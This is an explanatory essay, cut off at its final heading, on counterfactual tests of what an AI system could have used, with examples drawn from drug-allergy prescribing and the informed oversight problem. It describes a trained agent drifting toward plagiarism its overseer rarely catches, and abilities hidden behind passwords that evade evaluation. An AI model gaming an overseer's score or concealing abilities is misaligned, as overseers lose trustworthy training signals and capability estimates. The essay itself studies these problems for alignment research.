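# Counterfactual tests of what an AI system could have taken into account, and their limits

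## Why ask what a system could have taken into account

A counterfactual test of an AI system checks whether the system could have used information that it ignored. The tester makes a small change to the system and runs it again. If the changed version uses the information, and the change did not supply it, the tester concludes that the original could have used it too. The question behind the test has a particular history in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, but it comes up whenever a system gives a poor answer despite having a relevant fact available.

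Suppose a patient comes to hospital with pneumonia. The allergy field in the electronic record is empty, but a free-text note from years earlier mentions that the patient's throat swelled after a dose of penicillin. A physician asks an AI model what to prescribe, and the model recommends amoxicillin-clavulanate, a common antibiotic in the penicillin family. The physician would see the same wrong recommendation in each of three cases. The note may never have reached the model, because the hospital's software passed on only the structured fields. The model may have received the note but been unable to use it, for example because it had never learned that amoxicillin is a penicillin. Or the model may have had the note and everything it needed to act on it, and recommended the drug anyway.

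### Some terms

The model in this example is a neural network, a program made of many layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, combines the results and passes them on. These weights are the network's parameters. A large language model, which is a network that produces text, has billions of them. Training sets the parameters by running the network on many examples, measuring the error in each output, and adjusting them slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on little data.

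A prompt is the text that a model receives as input, here the physician's question plus whatever the software pasted in from the record. Internal states are the numbers that the layers compute in turning the prompt into an answer, and they differ with every prompt. Parameters stay the same from one patient to the next, so the patient's allergy can reach the model only through the prompt. The general fact that amoxicillin is a penicillin is normally stored in the parameters.

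A counterfactual statement describes what would have happened if something had been different, such as "if the note had been at the end of the prompt, the model would have recommended another drug." Such a statement can be true even though the note was somewhere else. A tester can check it by copying the whole system, changing one thing and running it again, which is impossible with a human doctor. This produces a variant, which is a copy of the original system with a specified change to its input, settings or parameters.

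### The same failure in real records

Facts can be missing from a record before any model reads it. *Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation* (Bakor and Ramírez, 2026) compared the allergy records of 223 patients in two systems, one used by primary-care doctors in Madrid and the other by a large hospital there. Only the hospital system held an allergy record for 94 patients, and only the primary-care system held one for 36. For five patients, the allergy appeared only in free-text notes, where automatic prescribing alerts may miss it. One patient went into anaphylactic shock after receiving amoxicillin because nobody had entered the allergy in the electronic record. A language model reading that record would have been no more able than the prescriber to take the allergy into account.

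Models also miss allergies that are stated in their input. In *RxEval*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked sixteen language models to choose the right drugs, doses and routes in 1,547 multiple-choice questions built from real hospital records. Doctors often record allergies only in their notes, so the researchers first had another model extract the allergies and list them under a heading. Even so, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose enoxaparin for a patient with a documented heparin allergy. Chen and colleagues class this as an oversight error, one that takes no reasoning to avoid, which is slightly too strong because the model has to know that enoxaparin is a form of heparin.

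In a more telling follow-up, they collected 137 cases in which two of Google's Gemini Flash models had picked a drug from the patient's allergy list, and ran each question again with that list repeated word for word at the end of the prompt. In 117 cases (85.4%), the model no longer chose any drug on the list. The repetition added no information about the patient, so in most of these cases the models apparently could have used the allergy the first time. The experiment had no control that repeated an irrelevant part of the record instead, so a few of the 117 answers may have changed only because the prompt did. Repeating the list is also a cue that it matters. In the other 20 cases, the models may have been unable to use the allergy, or may have needed a different cue.

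Real inability is harder to document. Chen and colleagues also describe reasoning errors, in which a model fails to draw a conclusion from what it reads. For example, GPT-5.4 prescribed intravenous magnesium sulfate, which the kidneys have to clear, to a patient whose high creatinine level pointed to failing kidneys. But the term "reasoning error" describes the mistake, not its cause. The same model might well draw the inference if someone asked it about the kidneys first, and one wrong answer can't show whether it would.

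### Why the difference matters

One reason to ask is that the right repair depends on the answer. If the note never reached the model, the hospital has to fix the software that assembles the prompt, and further training won't help. If the model lacks the knowledge to interpret the note, training or a more capable model might help. If the model could have used the note and didn't, reordering the prompt or adding a separate allergy check may be enough, and more medical knowledge may not help. In the RxEval comparison, three medically fine-tuned models beat their general-purpose counterparts by at most 2.2 points on a 100-point accuracy score.

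Correctly identifying why a system failed doesn't guarantee that the failure will be easy to fix, though. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, 400 patient cases, of which 144 contained a hazard that called for action. The model's answers flagged 65 of them. The researchers then trained a probe, a small model that reads a given piece of information from another model's internal states. Given one hazardous and one harmless case at random, the probe ranked the hazardous one higher about 98% of the time. The internal states therefore contained a distinction that was mostly missing from the answers. Yet when the researchers altered those states to correct the answers, their best setting on this model fixed only 19 of the 79 missed hazards and lost 4 of the 65 correct detections.

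Trust depends on the diagnosis too. A physician who knows that a model never sees free-text notes can read the notes herself and rely on the model for the rest. A model that sometimes uses what it reads and sometimes doesn't is harder to work with, because its successes are a weaker guide to the next case. Its written reasoning may not help much either. In the cancer-treatment questions of *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), the correct next step appeared in the reasoning but the final decision departed from it in 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model. A model can mention a step only to reject it, so some of these may be ordinary misjudgments. *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026) reports a similar gap for models that follow patients over time. The ranking of models by how well they recognized evidence correlated only weakly with their ranking by choice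 of next action (0.37, where 1 would mean identical rankings), so a hospital that picks the model best at spotting allergies may not get the one best at acting on them.

Asking what a system could have taken into account also helps us judge whether it did its best. People excuse a doctor who never saw the note but blame one who read it and forgot. Blame may not apply to a model, but anyone who trains a model by scoring its answers has to consider the same distinction, because the scores affect how the model behaves later.

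### The informed oversight problem

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, discussed this problem in two 2016 blog posts, "Adequate oversight" and "The informed oversight problem". In his setting, agent A is the system in training, and agent B is a more capable overseer that scores each of A's actions. Reinforcement learning uses these scores as rewards and adjusts A to take high-scoring actions more often. B wants A to act well by B's standards, but since A has limits, B can ask only that A do so "to the best of A's ability".

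B can make two mistakes in judging what A could have taken into account. If B marks A down for ignoring a fact that A had no means of using, the low score provides no useful training signal. If B fails to count a fact that A could have used, training doesn't encourage A to use it, and pushes A toward ignoring it when that makes A's actions look better.

Even a very capable overseer B escapes the second danger only if it meets a condition set out in Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covers alignment. U(y) stands for how good an action y really is by B's standards, and B(y) is the score B gives it. If B(y) is an "efficient" estimate of U(y) relative to A, then A pursues real quality by pursuing the score. Roughly, "efficient" means that B can make mistakes, but nothing available to A predicts which way B's score will err.

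B can know everything that A knew at the outset and still fail this condition, because A learns new facts while computing its answer. Arbital's simplest example is a Sudoku puzzle, which must have many solutions for the example to work. A solves the puzzle and hands over only part of the grid, which A now knows belongs to a solution. B is the better solver and finds many solutions, but most of them don't match A's fragment, so B can't tell whether the fragment belongs to any solution.

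In this case, B can easily fix the problem by rewarding A for showing the full grid. That remedy is hard to apply to Arbital's other example, a picture of a cat that may or may not contain a hidden message. A comment on the entry points out that a short proof can show that a picture contains a message, but not that it doesn't. If B can't tell the pictures apart, it has to score them all alike, so A gains nothing by leaving the message out.

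### The plagiarism example

Originality has the same asymmetry, and Christiano used plagiarism as the example. Suppose B asks A for an original short story. A's training data included a million stories, all of which B has also read and remembers better. A draws on one obscure tale, changing the names and setting but keeping the plot. B would see the copying at once if it compared the two texts, but it has only the new story, which gives no clue about which of the million to compare it with. A didn't have to search for the tale, because it came up during the writing.

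Some invented numbers show how this changes the incentives. Suppose an honest story earns 0.6, and a disguised copy earns 0.9 if B misses the copying and −1 if B catches it. If B catches copies with probability p, copying earns an average of 0.9(1 − p) − p = 0.9 − 1.9p, which beats honest work only when p is below about 16%. But p varies from source to source, and training favors whatever earns the most. So even if B catches half of all copies, A can drift toward copying the tales that B hardly ever traces, for which p may be close to zero.

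*All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) measured something close to this situation. Thirteen experts examined 50 AI-generated research documents on the presumption that the ideas were plagiarized. They found copying or heavy uncredited borrowing in 12 (24%), and the source papers' authors confirmed it. One of the 12 described an existing method step by step in new words, calling a weighted adjacency matrix a "resonance graph". Reviewers in an earlier study, who were judging novelty rather than looking for sources, had missed the copying.

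Gupta and Pruthi then had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 known papers and tested whether language models could detect the copying. The results separate comparing two texts from finding the right text to compare:

| What the checker had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The source paper itself | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| A search engine for papers | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Only what it remembered from training | 1.3% | 32.7% |

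GPT-4o probably did best from memory partly because it wrote the disguised versions. Every item in the test was a copy, so the figures don't measure false alarms. Still, the drop from the top row to the others shows that the difficulty is in finding the source.

Search has improved since then. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition to trace AI-written papers, each blended from two to four real ones, back to their sources in a collection of 100,000. The winning system placed 85% of the sources among its first ten candidates and 96% among its first hundred. An overseer could make a hundred comparisons, so B's position is much better than it looked in 2025 if the library is known and fits on a disk. However, the organizers had selected generated papers that kept recoverable traces of their sources, and technical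 vocabulary tends to survive paraphrase, while the plot of a story may not. No system found any source for one of the 200 papers. The organizers read it, saw no obvious connection to its source papers, and concluded that the model had apparently made it up.

Whether a text is a copy depends on how its author produced it, which the finished text may not show. If A looks up documents while it writes, B can read the log. But if A's parameters have memorized the tale, there is no log, and B needs some way to learn from A itself whether it copied the tale. Arbital considers letting B inspect A's thought process, but objects that B would then have to understand A's particular architecture.

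B therefore needs to know what A could have taken into account. If a slightly altered A, with no added information about the library, recognizes the borrowed plot and writes something else, then A could have taken the resemblance into account, and a score for acting to the best of A's ability should count it against the story. If A recognizes the plot only after someone pastes the old tale into its prompt, the prompt has supplied the missing fact, and B still doesn't know whether A could have noticed the copying unaided.

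## The test stated exactly

In the plagiarism example, the test was whether a "slightly altered" A would recognize the borrowed plot with "no added information". To get a definite answer, a tester has to specify how slight the alteration must be and what counts as adding information.

Call the system S, the information F and the task T. S could have taken F into account in doing T if at least one variant, S′, meets four conditions:

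1. Distance: S′ lies within a stated distance d of S.
2. Use: S′ uses F in doing T.
3. Resources: S′ has the same inputs and the same computing resources as S.
4. No supply: the change from S to S′ did not give it F.

In symbols, where ∃ means "there exists", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

Could(S, F, T) ⟺ ∃S′ [ dist(S, S′) ≤ d ∧ Use(S′, F, T) ∧ Res(S′) = Res(S) ∧ ¬Supply(S → S′, F) ]

"The same inputs" means that both versions get the same facts about the case, even if the change is a new instruction in the prompt. In the hospital example, T is choosing a drug, F is the patient's reaction to penicillin, and both versions get the same patient record.

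### What each condition rules out

Without a limit on distance, almost any model would count as able to do almost anything. A tester could overwrite all of a weak model's parameters with those of a stronger model of the same design. The resulting variant may well use the note, but that shows nothing about the weak model.

OpenAI's Codex, an early model for writing programs, is a less extreme case. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI made Codex by training GPT models further on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public code. The GPT models had solved almost none of a set of short Python problems, while the largest Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt at each. But the further training took about as much computing as the original training, so Codex's success is poor evidence of what GPT could already do. Distance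 is harder to measure, since a prompt and a parameter change have no obvious common scale.

The use condition is needed because a variant can get the right answer without using the information being tested. If the prompt includes "never prescribe a penicillin", the model will avoid amoxicillin-clavulanate for every patient, including ours, whatever their notes contain. The tester can detect this by changing the cause of the swollen throat in the note to a bee sting. If the model still avoids penicillins, it probably wasn't using the note.

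The resource condition covers both what the system receives and how much it can compute. Suppose the hospital's software never passed on the note, and the tester pastes it in. The new version avoids the drug, but the old one did not have that information. Allowing more attempts adds computing, but it can also add information. Codex produced at least one correct program for 70.2% of problems when given 100 attempts at each, against 28.8% with one attempt. Finding the correct program among the 100 requires running checks, which serve as an answer key. Chen, Tworek and colleagues separated the two effects using a further-trained version of Codex. It solved 37.7% of problems at the first attempt and 77.5% when the checks picked the best of 100. When the researchers instead picked the attempt to which the model had given the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. Most of the gain therefore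 depended on the answer key. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines ability only relative to a computing budget.

The no-supply condition excludes the prompt "this patient is allergic to penicillin", because any model that can read and knows about drugs would then pass, even if it could never have interpreted the note. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) separates such cases by scoring a model on the same task with nothing supplied, with the correct results of the earlier steps, and with false results. A model that scores badly with nothing supplied and well with correct results can do the last step, but the higher score doesn't show that it could have done the earlier steps itself. The false results help test the use condition, because a model misled by them must be relying on what it was given.

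F also has to be wide enough. The fact that amoxicillin-clavulanate is a penicillin isn't about the patient, but it may be what the model lacked. If the question is whether the model had everything it needed, F must include this fact as well as the content of the note. Otherwise a tester could teach the model this fact and still conclude that it could have used the note all along.

### The drug-allergy case worked through

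Suppose a tester collects 200 records of patients with infections usually treated with amoxicillin-clavulanate. Each record has a free-text note about the patient's throat swelling after penicillin. The tester then copies each record and changes the cause of the swelling in the note to a bee sting. A model that uses the notes should avoid penicillins in the originals and prescribe them in most of the copies. Every version of the model is given the same records and has the same maximum answer length. The figures below are invented.

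| Version | Avoids penicillins when the note describes a penicillin reaction | Avoids penicillins when the note describes a bee sting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20% | 18% | 2 points |
| Prompt: "check the notes for drug reactions" | 82% | 22% | 60 points |
| Fine-tuned on records about other drugs | 88% | 20% | 68 points |
| Added note-reading module | 97% | 19% | 78 points |

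The original model's gap is 2 points, which could easily be chance in samples of this size, so it hardly uses the notes. With the new prompt, the gap is 60 points. The same prompt accompanied the bee-sting copies, so it can't have revealed which patients were allergic. It also doesn't mention that amoxicillin-clavulanate is a penicillin. If one added sentence counts as a small change, this variant meets all four conditions, so the original model could have used notes of this kind.

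That conclusion applies to a type of record. The prompted model still prescribed a penicillin to 18% of the allergic patients, and our patient might be among them. To judge one case, the tester should run the variant several times on that patient's record and on its bee-sting copy.

The fine-tuned version learned from records of reactions to aspirin, codeine and sulfa drugs. If none of these records mentions penicillin, the model can't have learned the fact about this patient or the fact about the drug from them. It may have learned a habit of comparing notes with prescriptions, but it is harder to tell whether the model had that habit already. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a way to measure whether fine-tuning brings out an existing ability or teaches a new one.

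Real experiments make the fine-tuned result plausible. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models trained to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password, then fine-tuned to show it without one. A few good demonstrations were often enough, even when they came from a restricted part of the task. When the researchers had no demonstrations but could judge answers, rewarding good answers also often worked, though less reliably. The researchers had locked these abilities deliberately, and fine-tuning may not fix an ordinary failure to read notes as easily.

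The note-reading module has the best score but is the least informative about the original model. It is a second model that reads the free text and writes "penicillin allergy" at the top of the prompt. This breaks the no-supply condition, because the main model acts on a conclusion that another system reached, and the resource condition, because the module adds computing that the main model didn't have before. In the RxEval follow-up, by contrast, researchers repeated word for word an allergy list that the model had already received. A hospital that only wants safe prescriptions should probably still buy the module.

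### One success and many failures

To claim that S could have used F is to claim that at least one variant meets the conditions, so finding one proves it. To disprove it, a tester would have to show that every variant within the distance fails, and there are too many to try. Adding twenty words from a vocabulary of 10,000 already gives 10⁸⁰ possible prompts. Most are gibberish, but nobody can check the rest one by one.

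If the prompt in the table had failed, the fine-tuned model would have been just as good, and the original model would have had the same ability. The failure would have shown only that this prompt didn't bring the ability out.

The writer Gwern made this argument about OpenAI's 2020 language model in *GPT 3*, under the heading "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". Several of the model's reported failures disappeared when people changed the prompt. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 first scored below chance, but with better prompts it scored above 70%. It translated from French worse when given ten worked examples than when given only the labels "French" and "English". A tester who tried only the ten examples, which looks like the more careful method, would have underestimated the model.

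The same asymmetry limits safety testing. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. A model that completes a dangerous task in a test has the ability, but if it fails, somebody else may still find a prompt that works.

A failed search is still evidence that no suitable variant exists, and it is stronger evidence if the search was likely to find one. Suppose a tester initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a suitable variant exists, and that the search has a 90% chance of finding it if it does. If the search fails, the probability that one exists drops to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%. If the search had only a 10% chance of success, the probability would still be about 47%. These numbers are invented too, and the search's chance of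 success is usually the harder one to estimate, particularly when the search takes substantial resources. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) gives more mundane reasons not to read much into one wrong answer. The wording may have been ambiguous, the model may have had an unlucky run, or the scoring program may have misread the answer.

Luck can also produce a right answer, so "one success" has to mean one variant that uses F dependably. The largest Codex solved one of its problems with a probability of only 0.005 per attempt. In 100 independent attempts, it would produce at least one correct solution about 39% of the time (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* handles this with two thresholds on the probability of solving a problem. Below the lower one, success is practically impossible, and above the upper one, the model can solve the problem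 reliably. Between them, the model sometimes solves the problem, but a lucky answer doesn't establish a dependable ability. For a dangerous ability, a tester might reasonably set the upper threshold low, since one success in 200 attempts could do harm.

### The definition in the Codex paper

The closest published definition is in an appendix to the Codex paper. A model counts as "capable" of a task X if it has the capacity to do X, even if that capacity is latent and doesn't show in its ordinary behavior. The appendix gives two conditions, either of which is sufficient:

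- People can get the model to do X by changing the prompt, by fine-tuning it on much less data than its original training used, by altering its internals ("model surgery"), or by some other technique that "harnesses capabilities latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities".
- People can construct another task, Y, that the model can solve only by doing X, and the model is capable of Y.

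The first route is nearly the same as the variant test. "Much less data" limits the distance, and the quoted phrase serves as the no-supply condition. But applying that phrase requires the tester to already be able to tell a latent ability from a new one, which is often the point in dispute. The definition also sets no explicit limit on computing, so a hundred attempts with an answer key might count.

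Chen, Tworek and colleagues needed this definition to separate misalignment from incompetence. They call a model intent misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, and it can both output A and distinguish situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. They offer these as sufficient conditions and concede in a footnote that the definition has "various problems and subtleties". Attributing either ability to the model amounts to claiming that some variant exists, so showing misalignment this way requires finding a variant for each. If either ability is missing, the model may be incompetent instead.

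Their experiment tested whether Codex writes worse programs after reading bad ones. They took 30 of the Python problems and wrote one subtly wrong solution to each. Typical bugs were a count off by one or a single mistyped character, so the code usually ran but gave a wrong answer. They then set Codex 158 problems. Before each problem, the prompt contained three solved examples with correct code, three with subtle bugs, or no examples. The examples never included the problem Codex had to solve. Some prompts also included an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs.

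Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap was wider in larger models. The instruction helped a little but didn't close the gap. Codex also did significantly worse with no examples than with correct ones. Programming models have improved greatly since 2021, so the result now matters mainly for the reasoning behind it.

The correct examples worked as a variant because they showed that Codex could write better code and didn't give it the solution to the problem at hand. The argument for the other half of the definition is weaker. Chen, Tworek and colleagues assumed that Codex could easily be fine-tuned to detect the instruction to write correct code, and inferred that it could distinguish users who wanted correct code from users who didn't. The assumption is plausible, but they used it in place of a variant that the argument needs.

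They also considered that the buggy examples might be so unlike the training data that Codex could write good code after good examples but not after bad ones. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because such bugs are common in public code. That's reasonable, but the variant that succeeded still never saw the buggy examples. A better test would keep those examples in the prompt and lightly fine-tune Codex, on other problems, to write correct code after them.

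### How later work changed it

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) adopted and revised the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Under their version, a model is capable of task X in setting Y if people can quickly tune it to do X well there, relative to the effort of learning X from scratch. What counts as "small" therefore depends on how hard the task is to learn. Naming the setting also addresses the problem with Codex, because writing good code after good examples and writing it after bad ones count as separate abilities. They call the definition provisional and hope for better ones.

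They use it to define goal misgeneralization, in which a model keeps its abilities in a new situation but directs them at the wrong goal. One of their agents learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that took the wrong order, the agent followed the bot and received repeated penalties. The agent observed these penalties, so it had information that something was wrong. It could still avoid obstacles skillfully, but that alone doesn't show that it could have taken the penalties into account. To show that, a tester would need a quickly tuned version of the agent that stops following the bot when the penalties start.

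Another of their examples comes closer to passing the variant test. They showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten dialogues about sums with two unknown numbers, in which the model asks for the unknowns before answering. Then they gave it 6 + 2. Gopher asked "What's 6?", received the reply "6", and correctly answered 8. The reply added no information to the question, so Gopher apparently had what it needed to answer without asking.

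*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a narrower definition. An ability is latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the internal states while the model runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. The ability must also survive small changes of wording. If the prompt in the allergy case had failed and only fine-tuning had worked, the ability would probably count as absent under this definition, but could still count as latent under the Codex definition. The password-locked models are a reason to prefer the wider definition. A tester who didn't know the password might try thousands of prompts without success and wrongly call the ability absent, when a little fine-tuning would have revealed it.

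### Does solving Y show that the model did X?

The second route in the Codex definition, through another task Y, soon drew an objection. Beth Barnes, who co-wrote the Codex paper, repeated the definition in a 2021 post encouraging other researchers to measure alignment. A commenter replied that this second route works only if the tester knows something about the model's internals.

Suppose Y is prescribing safely for patients with penicillin reactions, and X is recognizing that amoxicillin-clavulanate is a penicillin. A model might do Y without X, even though Y seems to require it. It might have learned that patients whose notes mention a swollen throat usually get azithromycin, and prescribe that without ever connecting amoxicillin-clavulanate to penicillin. A tester who sees only the prescriptions can't tell whether the model relied on this pattern or recognized the drug as a penicillin.

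The commenter's version is more general. From outside, a tester can know at most that solving Y requires some step Z whose result entails the result of X. The model may compute Z and go straight on to Y without separating out X. If that counted as doing X, the model would also count as doing everything that follows logically from what it computes, however long the proof. Success at Y would therefore show at most that the model contains enough information for X. The commenter added that if the model can separate out X, suitable prompting or fine-tuning should get it to do so, and the first route already covers that case.

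Barnes agreed that the argument needs some assumptions about what happens inside the model, but wanted to be less strict about the gap between what the model knows and X. If a model knows X together with something else, it might well realize X after thinking about the topic or learning a little more. Her concern was whether a model could use X in a plan that outsmarts people who don't know X, and a model one short step from X may be close enough to do that.

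She also doubted that prompting and fine-tuning would find every case. The part of a model that works out X might feed the part that makes plans without being connected to the part that produces answers. She compared this to people's subconscious knowledge, which guides what they do although they can't report it or train themselves to report it. Every attempt to make such a model state X would fail, so a tester who looked only at its statements would get a false negative.

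The commenter found this mostly plausible but pointed out that it changes the claim. Meeting Barnes's looser standard gives a tester good evidence that the model can do X, whereas meeting the original definition would demonstrate it. Failed attempts at prompting and fine-tuning must then count as some evidence that it can't. The commenter also distinguished doing arithmetic from outputting arithmetic. Success at Y may show that a calculation happens somewhere inside the model, but a charge of misalignment requires that the model could have output the better answer.

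In the variant test, the choice of T matters as much as the choice of F. A model might use an allergy note when it prescribes but fail to answer a question about the patient's allergies, or it might answer the question but not use the note when it prescribes. A tester who wants to know whether the model could have prescribed safely should therefore look for variants that change the prescription, rather than variants that only get the model to mention the allergy.

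## Holding information, using it and being able to use it

A system holds information if someone could in principle recover it from the system's internal states or parameters. It uses the information if its outputs would change appropriately when its representation of the information changed. It is able to use the information if it passes the variant test. To apply that test, a tester has to tell when a system uses the information, and the search for a variant often starts from evidence that the system holds it.

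The original model in the invented allergy trial hardly used the notes, although the prompt with the added sentence showed that it could. A system can also hold information it has no prospect of using. If the hospital encrypts the note and the model copies the encrypted text into its internal states, those states hold information about the patient's allergy, because anyone with the key could recover it. But no short prompt will get the model to break the encryption.

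### Why information isn't enough

In 2021, Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, tried to explain what it means in physical terms for a system to accumulate knowledge. One aim was to find out what a trained system has learned without relying on the system's answers.

An obvious candidate is mutual information, which measures the statistical dependence between two things. It is the number of yes-or-no questions about one thing that you save by learning the state of the other. Suppose an object could be in any of eight places in a shipping container, so finding it takes three questions. If a computer with a camera scans the container and stores the object's location, reading its memory saves all three questions, so the memory and the location share three bits of mutual information.

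Flint objects that the light reaching the camera also strikes the computer's metal case, leaving microscopic traces that depend on the object's location. A perfect measurement of the case might also reveal that location. By this measure the case has as much knowledge as the memory, although nothing in the computer can read those traces. Stray light would blur them in practice, but the argument doesn't depend on that. Knowledge requires information, but a system can contain information in a form it can't access or use.

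In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Flint tried to define knowledge by its effect on action. Suppose a go-kart's computer detects a right turn ahead and plans for it. If we swapped in a left turn at the last moment, the kart would handle it badly because it would already be steering right. A cruder kart drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course. The swap makes no difference to this kart, so by Flint's test it has no knowledge of the turn. If we add sensors and a hard drive that records everything, the cruder kart holds more information about the track than the planning kart does. But it still drives straight into the wall, so by the same test it still has no knowledge of the turn.

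This definition fails on another example. A ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coast, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. No action ever depends on it, yet Flint found it strange to deny that the map was knowledge. A commenter replied that the same is true of the kart's hard drive, which somebody could take out and read. The commenter suggested that the two differ in how much computation the reader needs. A map shows the coast directly, but someone with the sensor data would first have to work out the shape of the track.

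In a comment on a later post, Lorenzo proposed counting only the questions an observer could answer within a fixed amount of effort. Flint liked this idea and compared a chemistry textbook with the raw data behind it. An observer could answer more questions from the data, but could answer the useful ones with far less work from the textbook.

Another comment on *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* comes close to the variant test. It suggests that a map contains knowledge accessible to a helmsman if we could get him to use it without changing either much, for example by carrying the map aboard. The variant test is stricter here, because a helmsman who gets a map has a new input. The commenter also noticed that a helmsman bound for another coast would ignore the map unless we changed his destination. The variant test deals with this problem by naming the task, so what matters is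 whether he could use the map to sail along the coast it shows.

### What a probe shows

The usual evidence that a neural network holds a piece of information comes from a probe. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's internal states distinguish notes about penicillin reactions from notes about bee stings. She runs the model on several thousand labeled notes and saves the numbers that one layer computes for each. Without changing the model, she trains a small classifier to predict the label from these numbers, then tests the classifier on new notes. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Other probes are small neural networks with a layer of their own.

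If the probe does well, the model may have inferred that the patient reacted to penicillin and encoded this in its states. Or the states may just contain the words of the note, and the probe may have learned during its own training that "penicillin" near "swelled" means an allergy. A flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from the states, as long as they lose no information about the input.

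*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can do by itself. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the states of ELMo, a 2018 language model. They also gave each distinct word a random tag, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. ELMo could not have learned the random tags, so the probe had to memorize which tag went with which word. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's accuracies on the two tasks its selectivity.

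| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe scores 97.3% on the real task, a tenth of a point more than the linear probe, but it does almost as well on a random version of the task. Its score on the real task is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, this kind of probe scored higher on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

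Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that it makes individual words easier to tell apart.

Control tasks can themselves give misleading comparisons between probes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that extracts the answer with a prompt, and it scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By selectivity it would have been the worst probe in the comparison, but the other results suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that the states contribute nothing to the random task. The states contain the identity of each word, which a probe needs to look up a memorized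 tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how short a message could convey the labels to someone who already has the states, which avoids choosing a probe by its selectivity. A probe that has to memorize a lot requires a longer message.

Researchers still use control tasks, which give clear results in simple settings. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes on small models that track whether a sequence has an odd or even count scored almost 100%, while control probes stayed at chance, 50%. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, high selectivity indicates that a state "genuinely encodes" the property. That may be right, but it's still a claim about holding information, since the go-kart's hard drive would pass the same check.

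### Usable information

Disagreements about how powerful a probe should be are partly about who is supposed to be reading the information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the reader into the definition:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

Y is what we want to predict, such as whether a patient is allergic. X is the information the predictor is given, such as the states of one layer, and ∅ means that it is given no information about the case. V is the set of prediction rules the predictor may use, such as all linear probes. A rule that gives probability p to the true outcome has a surprise of −log₂ p, so a 50% guess has a surprise of one bit and a confident correct prediction has almost none. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average surprise, E[−log₂ f[x](y)], that rules f in V can approach, where f[x](y) is the probability that f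 gives to the true outcome y when given x, and E is the average over cases. I_V(X→Y) is the number of bits by which having X lowers this average for a predictor restricted to V.

If V contains every possible rule, the formula gives ordinary mutual information, also known as Shannon information. With a smaller V, the usable information can be zero even when the Shannon information is at its maximum. Suppose half of all patients are allergic, and the hospital stores each allergy as two random-looking bits, which match for allergic patients and differ for everyone else. Neither bit alone helps predict whether a patient is allergic, but the two together determine it, so the Shannon information is one bit. A linear probe can only add up the evidence from each bit separately, so its best rule is to give every patient a 50% chance of being allergic. That leaves the full one bit of uncertainty, so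 the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0.

Suppose a program now compares the two bits and writes 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A linear probe can read this new bit perfectly, so the usable information rises to 1 − 0 = 1. The Shannon information stays at one bit, and no processing of X can raise it, because Shannon's measure assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, who could already have made the comparison. Xu and colleagues use decryption as their example. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same Shannon information about the sender's plans, but a reader with ordinary skills learns almost nothing from the encrypted version.

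Each layer of a neural network does computation of this kind. A linear probe may fail on an early layer and succeed on a later one, even though the later layer computed everything from the earlier one. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the related point that a state can have high total information about something but low usable information if the encoding is highly nonlinear.

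Whether information counts as usable depends on V, the set of rules allowed for extracting it, and a researcher's probe isn't part of the model. To describe what the model could do, V would have to contain the rules that the model's later layers could apply after a small change. Nobody has a list of those rules, so researchers use linear probes as a stand-in.

### Erasing and swapping internal states

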